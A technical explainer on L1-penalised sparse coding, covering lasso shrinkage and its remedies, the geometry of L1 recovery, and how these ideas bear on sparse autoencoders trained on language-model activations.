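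Plain subgradient descent works less well because it treats the penalty like any other part of the objective and steps against the total slope. Consider a single coefficient with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, for which the solution is zero. Starting at 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, subgradient descent moves to 0.06, 0.024, −0.008, 0.062, 0.026 and −0.006. The penalty's slope jumps between 0.5 and −0.5 at zero, so the coefficient keeps crossing zero instead of settling there. ISTA with the same step size also moves to 0.06 and 0.024, but its next step would cross zero, so soft thresholding sets the coefficient to exactly zero, where it stays.

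Smaller steps keep the coefficient closer to zero, but it would still land exactly on zero only by coincidence. Bach and colleagues note that subgradient descent converges slowly and usually gives solutions that aren't sparse. SAEs also learn their weights by gradient descent, but their codes contain exact zeros because the encoder sets negative values to zero.

### What a good penalty should do

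Shrinkage also occurs in SAEs, but statisticians had studied it in regression long before. Fan and Li ask that a penalty lead to estimates with three properties:

- **Sparsity:** small coefficients become exactly zero.
- **Continuity:** a small change in the data never makes a coefficient jump.
- **Near-unbiasedness:** large coefficients undergo almost no shrinkage.

All three depend on p′(z), the slope of the penalty at a positive coefficient z. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a = z + p′(z). If the right-hand side has a positive minimum, any a below that minimum gives a zero coefficient, so the estimates are sparse. If the minimum is at z = 0, the coefficient grows continuously from zero once a passes the threshold; if it is at a larger z, the coefficient jumps. Large coefficients are not shrunk if p′(z) is zero for large z.

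The squared penalty gives estimates that are neither sparse nor nearly unbiased. Soft thresholding is sparse and continuous, but it shrinks every large coefficient by λ. Hard thresholding is also sparse and leaves large coefficients unchanged, but it is not continuous. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.49 gives 0 and an input of 0.51 gives 0.51, so a little noise can make an atom's coefficient jump from 0 to about 0.5. Penalties |z|ᵖ with p below 1 also make coefficients jump, because their slope is infinite at zero.

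Zhang (2010) points out in *Nearly unbiased variable selection under minimax concave penalty* that no convex penalty on the individual coefficients can have all three properties. A threshold of λ requires the penalty's slope to start at λ, and the slope of a convex penalty never falls as z increases, so it is always at least λ. The L1 penalty's slope stays at exactly λ, so L1 shrinks large coefficients the least of all convex penalties with this threshold. Shrinking them less requires a nonconvex penalty or more than one stage.

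### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to use the lasso only to choose the support, and then fit the chosen atoms by ordinary least squares. *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models* (Belloni and Chernozhukov, 2010) proves that, as the amount of data grows, this method converges at least as fast as the lasso. That holds even if the lasso misses some relevant variables, because the ones it misses tend to have small coefficients. In simulations with 100 observations and 500 variables, of which five mattered, refitting made little difference when the five coefficients were very small and clearly helped when they were of intermediate size.

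With orthogonal atoms, refitting turns soft thresholding into hard thresholding, so the coefficients no longer vary continuously with the data. Refitting also can't bring back an atom that the lasso dropped, and it gives an atom chosen by mistake its full least-squares coefficient. Some users discard small lasso coefficients before refitting. Belloni and Chernozhukov warn that doing this too aggressively can badly worsen the fit when many true coefficients are small but nonzero.

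The relaxed lasso (Meinshausen, 2007) is a compromise that applies a weaker L1 penalty to the chosen atoms in a second stage. For orthogonal atoms, the results range from soft to hard thresholding as the second penalty weakens. Users have to choose this penalty as well as λ, but the method often requires no more computation than the ordinary lasso. According to *The Relaxed Lasso*, a guide to the glmnet regression package, relaxed fits are much faster than best-subset selection when there are many variables.

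*The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties* (Zou, 2006) keeps the L1 penalty but gives each coefficient its own weight. The weight is 1 divided by a power of the absolute value of a first estimate, such as the least-squares coefficient, so coefficients with large first estimates get a small penalty. With orthogonal atoms and a power of 1, the surviving coefficients shrink by λ/|a| instead of λ. Once the weights are fixed, the problem is convex, and ordinary lasso software can solve it after the atoms are rescaled. The method needs a good first estimate, because a coefficient whose estimate is wrongly close to zero gets a heavy penalty and will probably be set to zero. With more atoms than data dimensions, least squares has no unique solution to use as the first estimate.

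Fan and Li give up convexity instead. Their SCAD penalty (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) has slope λ for coefficients up to λ, after which the slope falls linearly to zero at 3.7λ. They chose 3.7 because it came close to minimising the average squared error under an assumed distribution of coefficients, though nearby values did about as well. The slope of Zhang's minimax concave penalty (MCP) starts to fall immediately and reaches zero at γλ, where the user chooses γ. A large γ makes the penalty behave almost like L1, while a small γ reduces the shrinkage but makes the penalty less convex. Zhang measures departure from convexity by the fastest rate at which a penalty's slope falls. By this measure, MCP departs least from convexity among all penalties that start with slope λ and are flat beyond γλ.

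This is what the remedies do to the same three inputs, with λ = 0.5 and orthogonal atoms:

| Method | a = 3 | a = 1 | a = 0.2 | Continuous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso with refitting | 3 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Relaxed lasso, second penalty 0.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0 | No |
| Adaptive lasso, power 1 | 2.83 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| SCAD | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |

When atoms overlap, SCAD and MCP can have several local minima, and an algorithm may stop at a poor one. *One-Step Sparse Estimates in Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood Models* (Zou and Li, 2008) proposes replacing such a penalty with its tangent lines at the current coefficients, which makes each step a weighted lasso. Zhang instead follows a path of exact local solutions as λ decreases.

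Zhang's simulations suggest that the extra work can improve variable selection. In 100 repetitions with 300 observations and 200 correlated variables, Zhang counted how often each method found exactly the right variables. With 10 relevant variables and the same penalty level for all methods, the lasso succeeded in 45% of runs, SCAD in 71% and MCP in 77%. With 40 relevant variables, the lasso never succeeded, while SCAD did in 27% of runs and MCP in 81%. When each method used its best penalty level, these rates rose to 1%, 45% and 83%. The lasso's shrinkage leaves part of the true signal in the residual, and irrelevant variables that correlate with this remainder can enter the model. At the shared penalty level, MCP needed about a third more steps than the lasso, and SCAD needed nearly three times as many as the lasso.

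Shrinkage can still help when the data are noisy. The coefficients that pass a threshold are often those that noise has made too large, so moving them towards zero can reduce the error. Tibshirani and Wasserman cite work by Hastie and colleagues in which best-subset selection, which doesn't shrink coefficients, did well only when the signal was very strong compared with the noise.

### The Laplace prior does not produce sparse codes

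The lasso also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose x is Dz plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and each coefficient has a Laplace prior, with a density proportional to exp(−λ|z|). Apart from a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior density is ½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁. The lasso solution is therefore the posterior mode, the code with the highest posterior density. This does not establish that a Laplace prior describes sparse codes, or that the lasso works when real coefficients follow this distribution.

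But a Laplace distribution is continuous, so a coefficient drawn from it has zero probability of being exactly zero. *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* (Gribonval, Cevher and Davies, 2011) shows that long vectors of such draws are not even approximately sparse. By its formula, keeping only the largest 10% of the entries loses about 40% of the vector's squared length. The paper also shows that when such a vector is recovered from few enough random measurements, the minimum-L2 solution has a lower error than a sparse method that knows in advance where the largest entries are. So a Laplace distribution of coefficients can't explain why L1 methods succeed.

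Only the posterior mode has exact zeros. For one coefficient with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, the mode is exactly 0, but about 52% of the posterior probability lies on values more than 0.5 away from zero. *Bayesian nonparametric statistics, St-Flour lecture notes* (2024) explains that for long vectors, too, the mode estimates sparse vectors well with a suitable λ, while the full posterior is not sparse and performs worse. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full posterior "a useless object". It instead recommends a prior that randomly selects which coefficients are nonzero and then draws their values, so that all other coefficients are exactly zero.

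## When the cheapest L1 code is the right sparse code

A code found with an L1 penalty can have many zero coefficients and still use the wrong atoms. Whether it uses the right ones depends on the dictionary and on whether "right" means the sparsest code or the true code. The sparsest code of a data vector x has the fewest non-zero entries. The true code is the one that produced x, if x is a sparse combination of the atoms.

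The code with the smallest L1 norm is the right sparse code when the true code is sparse enough. Suppose x has a code with k non-zeros, and every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. Then x has no other code with k or fewer non-zeros, because the difference between the two codes would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. Donoho and Tanner (2005) point out in *Counting Faces of Randomly-Projected Polytopes When the Projection Radically Lowers Dimension* that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for random atoms to determine the code.

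Minimising the L1 norm avoids the search through combinations of atoms. With a known dictionary D and no noise, the problem is to

minimise ‖z‖₁ subject to Dz = x.

This is the basis pursuit of Chen and colleagues. Lasso solutions approach its solution as λ goes to zero.

### The projected cross-polytope

A code with an L1 norm of at most 1 is a weighted average of corners of the cross-polytope. Multiplying it by D gives the same weighted average of atoms and their negatives. The vectors these codes produce therefore fill the convex hull of the atoms and their negatives, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This shape is the cross-polytope projected by D. The smallest L1 norm of any code for x is the factor by which the shape must be scaled to put x on its boundary.

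The dictionary from the first example, with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.707, 0.707), flattens the octahedron into a hexagon. All six corners of the octahedron remain corners, but only six of its 12 edges become sides of the hexagon. The other six cross the interior, including the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The midpoint of that edge lies 0.707 from the origin, while the hexagon extends to 1 in the same direction because of the third atom. This is why the code (0.707, 0.707, 0) has an L1 norm of 1.414, while (0, 0, 1) rebuilds the same vector with a norm of 1. The edge from (1, 0) to (0, −1) is a side, so (1, −1, 0) is the code with the smallest L1 norm for the vector (1, −1).

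In *High-Dimensional Centrally Symmetric Polytopes with Neighborliness Proportional to Dimension*, Donoho (2006) studies which faces of the cross-polytope remain faces under such a projection. The support and signs of a code determine one face of the cross-polytope. When the atoms are in general position, the code is the unique L1 minimum exactly when the projection of that face is still a face. If the projected face passes through the interior of the projected polytope, another combination of atoms gives the same point with a smaller L1 norm. The sizes of the coefficients don't matter. Since L1 minimisation recovers (1, −1, 0), it also recovers (5, −0.1, 0).

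Kruschel and Lorenz (2013), in *Computing and Analyzing Recoverable Supports for Sparse Reconstruction*, use an equivalent test that works for any dictionary. A code z is the unique minimum exactly when the atoms in its support are linearly independent and some vector w satisfies

- ⟨dⱼ, w⟩ = 1 when zⱼ > 0,
- ⟨dⱼ, w⟩ = −1 when zⱼ < 0,
- |⟨dⱼ, w⟩| < 1 when zⱼ = 0.

These are nearly the KKT conditions of the lasso, with w in place of the residual divided by λ. Such a w is enough because any other code z′ of the same x has a larger L1 norm. To see this, note that ‖z‖₁ = ⟨w, Dz⟩ = ⟨w, Dz′⟩. The last expression is at most ‖z′‖₁, since every atom's inner product with w is at most 1 in absolute value. It is strictly smaller because the atoms in the support of z are independent, so z′ must use an atom outside that support.

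In the hexagon example, w = (1, −1) passes the test for the code (1, −1, 0) because its inner product with the third atom is 0. For a code that uses the first two atoms with positive signs, w would have to be (1, 1), which fails the test because its inner product with the third atom is 1.414.

### A case where L1 gives the denser code

In the hexagon, the cheaper code was also the sparser one. Three dimensions are enough for the opposite to happen. Let x be (1, 1, 0), and let the dictionary contain the orthogonal atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They rebuild x with coefficients of 1 and 1, at a cost of 2. Now add three atoms of length 1, spaced evenly around the bisector of the first two and each 30 degrees from it:

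(0.612, 0.612, 0.5), (0.919, 0.306, −0.25) and (0.306, 0.919, −0.25).

When these atoms are added, their components perpendicular to the bisector cancel, leaving a vector of length 2.598 along the bisector. Since x has length 1.414, each atom's coefficient is 1.414/2.598 = 0.544, and the code's L1 norm is 1.63. Minimising the L1 norm therefore gives a code with three atoms when two would be enough.

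The test confirms that the three-atom code is the unique minimum, because the vector w = (0.816, 0.816, 0) has an inner product of 1 with each of the three added atoms and 0.816 with each of the original two. For the two-atom code, w would need the form (1, 1, c). Its inner product with the first added atom is below 1 only if c is less than −0.45, and its inner products with the other two are below 1 only if c is greater than 0.90. No c meets both conditions, so the two-atom code fails the test.

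The code that uses the added atoms has a lower L1 norm because those atoms point more nearly along x. One unit of coefficient on an added atom contributes 0.866 in the direction of x, compared with 0.707 for an original atom. The L1 norm depends on this alignment, not on the number of atoms. The signs of the coefficients also matter. For the vector (1, −1, 0), which uses the same two original atoms, L1 minimisation does find the two-atom code, with w = (1, −1, 0).

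A positive λ can make the code less sparse. Suppose there is only one extra atom, (0.65, 0.65, 0.394), instead of three. With exact data, L1 minimisation now recovers the two-atom code of (1, 1, 0), as w = (1, 1, −1) proves. But if the lasso used only the two original atoms, its residual would be (λ, λ, 0), whose inner product with the extra atom is 1.3λ. That violates the KKT conditions, so the extra atom enters for every λ that leaves any coefficient non-zero. For λ = 0.1, the code is about (0.77, 0.77, 0.19). Shrinkage let irrelevant variables into the lasso in the same way in Zhang's simulations.

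### Duplicate atoms

If the dictionary contains the same atom twice, every division of a coefficient between the two copies has the same L1 norm, as in the earlier example D = (1 1). The dictionary maps two corners of the cross-polytope to the same point, and the edge between them collapses. Kruschel and Lorenz show that L1 minimisation recovers a code that uses only the longest atom in a dictionary unless another atom equals it.

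Near-duplicate atoms do have a unique code with the smallest L1 norm, but that code is sensitive to noise. Suppose two atoms in the plane are 5 degrees apart and x has length 1. If x lies along the first atom, the code is (1, 0). If noise turns x by 1 degree towards the second atom, the code becomes (0.80, 0.20). Someone who reads the code as a list of what is present would see a second feature appear, although x has barely changed.

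### All codes, or most of them

A polytope that is symmetric about the origin is called k-neighbourly if every set of k corners without an opposite pair spans a face (Linial and Novik, *How Neighborly Can a Centrally Symmetric Polytope Be?*). By Donoho's theorem, L1 minimisation recovers every code with at most k non-zeros exactly when the cross-polytope, projected by the dictionary, keeps all its corners and is k-neighbourly. The projection then loses none of the faces needed to recover those codes.

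Geometry limits k, however good the dictionary is. Kruschel and Lorenz, citing Donoho, report that k can't exceed (m + 1)/3 when the data have m > 2 dimensions and the dictionary has at least m + 2 atoms. In 512 dimensions, that allows at most 171 non-zeros. Linial and Novik prove that for n atoms the best possible k grows in proportion to m/(1 + log(n/m)), so the limit falls as the dictionary gets larger.

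Recovering most sparse codes is easier than recovering all of them. Donoho and Tanner (2010), in *Precise Undersampling Theorems*, show what share of the possible combinations of k atoms and their signs L1 minimisation recovers. For atoms in general position, this share is the number of faces with k corners that the L1 ball has after the projection, divided by the number it has before. In the hexagon example, the share is 6 out of 6 for codes that use one atom and 6 out of 12 for codes that use two.

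SAE codes have no negative entries, so the vectors that have a code with L1 norm at most 1 fill the convex hull of the atoms and the origin, without the reversed atoms. L1 minimisation recovers the codes on a support if the support's atoms span a face that doesn't contain the origin. Atoms outside the support only need ⟨dⱼ, w⟩ < 1, so an atom that points away from w always meets the condition. In the hexagon dictionary, L1 minimisation recovers the codes on two of the three pairs of atoms. Donoho and Tanner treat this case by projecting a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, instead of a cross-polytope.

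For large random dictionaries, the share of codes with k non-zeros that L1 minimisation recovers drops abruptly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as k grows. Donoho and Tanner (2006) calculated where this happens in *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization*. With 10m atoms in m dimensions, L1 minimisation recovers the vast majority of non-negative codes with up to 0.241m non-zeros. For 5,120 atoms in 512 dimensions, a little larger than Bricken and colleagues' dictionary, that is about 123 non-zeros. The limit is 0.188m, or about 96, for codes with both signs. If L1 minimisation has to recover every non-negative code, the limit is 0.060m, or about 30.

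The threshold is exact only in the limit of large problems, but simulations match it closely. Donoho and Tanner's review describes simulations using codes with 1,600 entries and data with 160 to 1,440 dimensions. They solved 200 random problems for each combination of size and sparsity, and the success rate fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0 in a narrow band around the predicted curve.

The 0.241 threshold depends on strong assumptions. The atoms are random (independent Gaussian vectors, for example), the data contain no noise, a solver finds the exact minimum, and the result applies to typical supports rather than to any particular one. None of these assumptions holds in SAE training, where the atoms are learned, the reconstruction is imperfect, the encoder only approximates the solver, and the features of real text tend to occur in related groups. Atoms for related features may point in similar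 directions, as in the three-dimensional failure. The threshold is better seen as evidence that L1 minimisation can work well in overcomplete dictionaries than as a forecast for a trained SAE.

*Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) shows that, for many kinds of random dictionary, non-negativity alone determines the code only up to about k = 2m − n non-zeros, where m is the number of dimensions and n is the number of atoms. With 512 dimensions and 600 atoms, a non-negative code with fewer than about 424 non-zeros is usually the only one that fits. With more than twice as many atoms as dimensions, 2m − n is negative, and non-negativity alone fails even for very sparse codes. SAE dictionaries are usually far larger than that, so SAEs also need a penalty or constraint that favours sparse codes.

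### Coherence and restricted isometry

Face counts are difficult to compute for a given dictionary. Coherence is much easier. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, for atoms of length 1, and people usually write it as μ. If

k < ½(1 + 1/μ),

L1 minimisation recovers every code with k non-zeros, and each of them is also the sparsest code of its vector.

To prove this, let z be a code with k non-zeros, and let z + h be another code of the same vector, so that Dh = 0. Taking the inner product of Dh with atom dⱼ shows that |hⱼ| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' absolute values, so |hⱼ| is at most μ/(1 + μ) times ‖h‖₁. If k is below the limit, the absolute values of h on the support of z add up to less than half of ‖h‖₁. Adding h to z can therefore lower the L1 norm on that support only by less than it raises the norm on the other entries, so z +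 h has a larger L1 norm than z.

This guarantee is very conservative. The five-atom dictionary above has a coherence of 0.919, which gives k < 1.04, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. Any dictionary of 5,120 atoms in 512 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.042, so the guarantee covers codes with at most 12 non-zeros. Coherence is also as high for two opposite atoms as for two identical ones, although opposite atoms don't compete to represent the same vector in a non-negative code.

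The restricted isometry property (RIP) looks at groups of atoms instead of pairs. A dictionary has it at level δ if

(1 − δ)‖z‖₂² ≤ ‖Dz‖₂² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖₂²

for every code z with at most k non-zeros. In other words, any k atoms behave almost as if they were orthogonal. For k = 2 and atoms of length 1, the smallest possible δ is simply the coherence. If the property holds for codes with 2k non-zeros at any level below 1, two different codes with k non-zeros can't rebuild the same vector, since their difference would be a non-zero code that D maps to zero. At a small enough δ, L1 minimisation also finds the code, and with noisy data its error is at most proportional to the noise.

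In *Decoding by Linear Programming*, Candès and Tao used an early form of this condition, the "uniform uncertainty principle", to explain why L1 succeeds. *Linear Program Relaxation of Sparse Nonnegative Recovery in Compressive Sensing Microarrays* adapts it to non-negative codes. But RIP is only a sufficient condition, so a dictionary that fails it may still recover every sparse code. Neighbourliness is both necessary and sufficient, as Stojnic (2013) points out in *A rigorous geometry-probability equivalence in characterization of ℓ1-optimization*.

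### Stable dictionaries with unstable codes

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so nobody can check directly whether an SAE has found the true code. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies a weaker requirement, that two SAEs trained on the same data should learn nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms. If they disagree, at least one is wrong about the true features. All the SAEs in the experiments are variants of TopK, which keeps the k largest values for each input and sets the rest to zero. None uses an L1 penalty, so the results bear on sparse codes in general and only indirectly on L1.

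Their first theorem shows that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. In a small version of the construction, k = 2 and the atoms are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894). The vector (1, 1) has one code with coefficients 1 and 1 on the first two atoms, and another with 0.745 and 0.745 on the last two. Both codes are exact and have two non-zeros, so an encoder that only has to limit the number of non-zeros and the error could use either. In the general construction, all the atoms lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, so any k linearly independent atoms can rebuild any vector in it.

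That makes the theorem a worst case. A dictionary confined to k dimensions is of little use when k is 40 and the activations have 768 dimensions. The alternative codes can also require negative coefficients, which ordinary SAEs don't allow. For example, the vector (1, 0) needs coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75 on the second pair. An L1 penalty would break the tie for (1, 1) in favour of the second pair, because its code has an L1 norm of 1.49 instead of 2, but this doesn't make the second pair the true one.

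The second theorem gives conditions under which codes are stable. Checking RIP for a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and k = 40 would mean examining about 3 × 10⁹⁶ sets of atoms. Nelson and colleagues therefore define an approximate RIP, which has to hold only for the combined supports of any two codes the SAE produces. Suppose two SAEs both have this property and a small enough reconstruction error. If no atoms always occur together and the codes on each support are varied enough, then the two dictionaries and their codes nearly match, and the difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

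The proof treats each support as a flat patch that approximates part of the data. If the patches are well separated and fit the data closely, each patch of one SAE must lie near a patch of the other. An atom shared by two patches lies where they intersect, so the atoms must match as well. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the argument in the proof checker Lean, with help from GPT-6 Astra, they found their original assumption about varied codes was too weak and replaced it. Lean now checks the main argument, but not the step that derives the argument's diversity condition from the new assumption.

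For activations of length 1 and k = 40, the formal version of the theorem requires every reconstruction error to be below 10⁻³³, which is far smaller than the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on a language model have mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, or a typical distance of about 0.4 from the target. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these SAEs, although it identifies properties that could make codes stable.

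To measure stability, they trained SAEs with different random seeds, paired the most similar atoms, and compared the supports of the codes for the same inputs. They measured agreement as the number of atoms in both supports divided by the number in either. They also computed codes for each learned dictionary with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits all chosen coefficients after every step. This separates the quality of the dictionary from that of the encoder.

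On synthetic data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, pairs of TopK SAEs had an agreement of only 0.11. AbsTopK, a variant that keeps the largest values of either sign, reached 0.49. Some of that gain was to be expected, because the synthetic codes had negative coefficients, which TopK can't represent. Orthogonal matching pursuit with the AbsTopK dictionaries reached 0.91, so the encoder caused much of the remaining disagreement. A five-step encoder modelled on ISTA, combined with a penalty on overlap between atoms that an input might use together, raised agreement to 0.997.

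The results on activations from the language model Pythia-160M were less tidy:

| SAE variant (k = 40) | Mean squared error | Overlap among atoms used together | Similarity of dictionaries | Agreement of supports, SAE encoder | Agreement of supports, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK with overlap penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
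| The same with five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An agreement of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share roughly 23 of their 40 active atoms on an input. Two AbsTopK SAEs share about 31. The overlap penalty raised matching pursuit's agreement from 0.398 to 0.472, as the theory predicts, but it lowered the agreement between the SAEs' own encoders. On activations from the vision model DINOv2, the same penalty raised the encoders' agreement from 0.524 to 0.585.

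The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both models but also the lowest agreement between encoders, even though the second theorem predicts near-perfect agreement once the error is small enough. Nelson and colleagues suspect that agreement is low because training gets stuck in different solutions, not because the encoder is too weak.

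## What the penalty acts on in a sparse autoencoder

In the lasso, every coefficient is a free variable, and the penalty acts on it directly. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes the coefficients from the activation vector, so training can change them only by changing weights that all inputs share.

### One activation vector through the network

In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, each latent j has an encoder vector wⱼ, a bias bⱼ and an atom dⱼ of length 1. All latents share a learned offset x₀. For an activation vector x, the network computes

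uⱼ = ⟨wⱼ, x − x₀⟩ + bⱼ

zⱼ = max(uⱼ, 0)

x̂ = x₀ + Dz.

The first two lines are the encoder. It computes a pre-activation uⱼ for each latent, and the ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The decoder, in the last line, adds up the atoms, weighted by the code z. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise

½‖x − x̂‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

averaged over the inputs. Bricken and colleagues leave out the one half and average the squared error over the 512 entries of the vector, but sum the L1 term over the latents. Their λ therefore corresponds to a value 256 times as large in the formula above.

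In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) use no offset and the same vector for the encoder and the atom, so wⱼ = dⱼ. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it. Tying the weights did not reduce performance on the residual stream, the running sum that a language model passes from layer to layer, but it somewhat reduced performance on activations from inside the layers.

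As a small example, we can add a third atom to the two from the ISTA example. The encoder vectors equal the atoms, and every bias is −0.5. If the offset x₀ is (1, 1) and the activation vector x is (3, 1), then x − x₀ is again (2, 0).

| Latent | Atom | Inner product with x − x₀ | Pre-activation | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
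| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0 |

The decoder returns (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.92, 1.56). With λ = 0.5, the reconstruction error is 0.16 and the penalty is 1.1, for a loss of 1.26. The lasso still uses only the first atom, with a coefficient of 1.5, for a loss of 0.875.

### Shared weights instead of free coefficients

Gradient descent can improve this code only through the weights. Let r be the residual x − x̂, which is (0.08, −0.56) here. For an active latent, the slope of the loss with respect to the pre-activation is

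λ − ⟨dⱼ, r⟩.

This is 0.42 for the first latent and 0.90 for the second, so training lowers both pre-activations. With a step size of 0.1, the second bias falls from −0.5 to −0.59, and the second encoder vector moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.42, 0.8), away from the first atom. If the offset doesn't change, the same input now has the code (1.29, 0.25, 0).

But the step also changes activations for other inputs. For an activation vector equal to the offset plus twice the second atom, the second latent's activation falls from 1.5, the lasso's value, to 1.19.

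At a minimum of the average loss, the slopes for each bias must average to zero, so ⟨dⱼ, r⟩ equals λ on average over the inputs that activate latent j. The lasso's KKT conditions require this equality for every such input. They also limit an atom's correlation with the residual when its coefficient is zero. An SAE has no such limit, because the slope is zero whenever a latent is off, however well its atom would fit the residual.

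The atoms also move during training. Each input shifts the atoms of its active latents towards the residual, in proportion to their activations. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by fitting the dictionary to common inputs, whereas the dictionary is fixed in the lasso.

The loss is an average over inputs, so the penalty applies to the codes of all inputs together. The penalty is the same whether every input has 20 latents with activation 1, or half the inputs have 40 such latents and the rest have none.

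### Where the exact zeros come from

An SAE's codes are non-negative, so ‖z‖₁ is the sum z₁ + … + zₙ, which has a constant slope and no kink. The boundary at z = 0 holds codes at zero, as the kink in |z| does for coefficients in the ordinary lasso.

In two dimensions, the non-negative part of the diamond is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With orthogonal atoms, the targets that land on (1, 0) fill a wedge of 135 degrees, compared with 90 for the full diamond, because any negative second coordinate also becomes zero.

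The ReLU enforces this boundary by setting every negative pre-activation to exactly zero, with or without a penalty. In an untrained SAE with random encoder vectors and zero biases, about half of the pre-activations are negative. The penalty makes the codes sparser by pushing more pre-activations below zero.

In the earlier example of a single coefficient with a = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, plain subgradient descent kept crossing zero because the slope of |z| changes sign there. If z = max(u, 0) and gradient descent updates u instead, then starting from 0.1 with a step size of 0.1, u moves to 0.06, 0.024 and −0.008. It stops there because the loss no longer depends on u, and z is exactly zero.

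A squared penalty pushes much less near the boundary, because its slope is zero there. With ½λz² in this example, u would settle at 0.13 and the latent would stay active. An SAE with a squared penalty still has some exact zeros, since the reconstruction error alone can push a pre-activation below zero, but latents that improve the reconstruction only slightly remain active.

The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives figures for SAEs with 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. Raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced L0, the average number of active latents, from 99.6 to 20.1, and raised the normalised squared error from 0.03 to 0.13. (The loss has no factor of one half.) But L0 can change substantially while the L1 norm barely changes. In some cases, training for twice as long with half as many latents lowered L0 by 30% but changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less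 than 1%. A latent with an activation of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the L1 norm, but L0 counts it the same as any other active latent.

### The encoder as one step of ISTA

The encoder has nearly the same form as the first step of ISTA, the iterative solver for the lasso. Starting from the all-zero code, the residual is x − x₀, and one step for non-negative codes gives

zⱼ = max(⟨dⱼ, x − x₀⟩/L − λ/L, 0).

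This is an SAE encoder with wⱼ = dⱼ/L and bⱼ = −λ/L. The encoder weights are proportional to the transposed dictionary, and the bias sets the threshold. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the SAE encoder this way with L = 1, then learns the weights and biases without these constraints.

Cunningham and colleagues use tied weights, which preserve this form except that the biases are learned. If the atoms are also orthogonal, a single step with L = 1 and a bias of −λ solves the non-negative lasso exactly. The λ in the loss influences the thresholds but doesn't set them, and when the atoms aren't orthogonal, the best biases need not equal −λ and can differ between latents.

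When the encoder has its own weights, training moves them away from the atoms. Anthropic starts training with biases of zero and encoder vectors equal to the atoms. In a replication published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees) between a latent's trained encoder vector and its atom. Bricken and colleagues saw a reason for such differences in three latents for base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). The three atoms were similar, but the encoder vectors tilted further apart, which helped distinguish the three kinds of text. The second encoder vector in the numerical example tilted away from the first atom in the same way.

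### What a single step misses

In the example, the lasso leaves the second atom out because the first already accounts for the whole vector, an effect called explaining away. The encoder can't do this, because it computes each pre-activation independently of the other latents' activations. Gregor and LeCun (2010) describe the same problem in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, using two edge detectors of similar orientation. If an edge matches the first, a good code uses only that one, but a one-layer encoder activates both.

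Gregor and LeCun measured the cost on 10 × 10 patches of photographs. They fixed a dictionary, computed the exact lasso codes, and trained encoders to predict them. One encoder had a single layer with soft thresholding. Another, learned ISTA, followed this layer with further steps in which the latents could inhibit each other. The table gives the squared distance between the predicted and the exact codes:

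| Method | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA, one step, no learning | 21 | 22 |
| Single layer | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| Learned ISTA, one further step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Learned ISTA, seven further steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

A single learned layer does far better than one step of a standard solver, but one more step removes about half of the remaining error. These encoders also had an advantage over SAEs because they were trained on exact codes, which SAEs never see.

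Amortised inference means computing codes with one trained function instead of solving a new problem for each input. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss of accuracy, which is 1.26 − 0.875 = 0.385 in the numerical example. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

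Better encoder weights can reduce the gap but usually can't close it. The encoder vector (0, 1.25) would solve the problem with the input above, because its inner product is 1 with the second atom and 0 with the first. But its inner product with the third atom is also 1. No other vector would work either, because the second atom equals the third plus 1.2 times the first, so an encoder vector with no positive response to either the first or the third has none to the second. A negative bias can block weak cross-talk, but it also blocks weak activations of the right atom. L1 minimisation recovers every code that uses a single atom of this dictionary.

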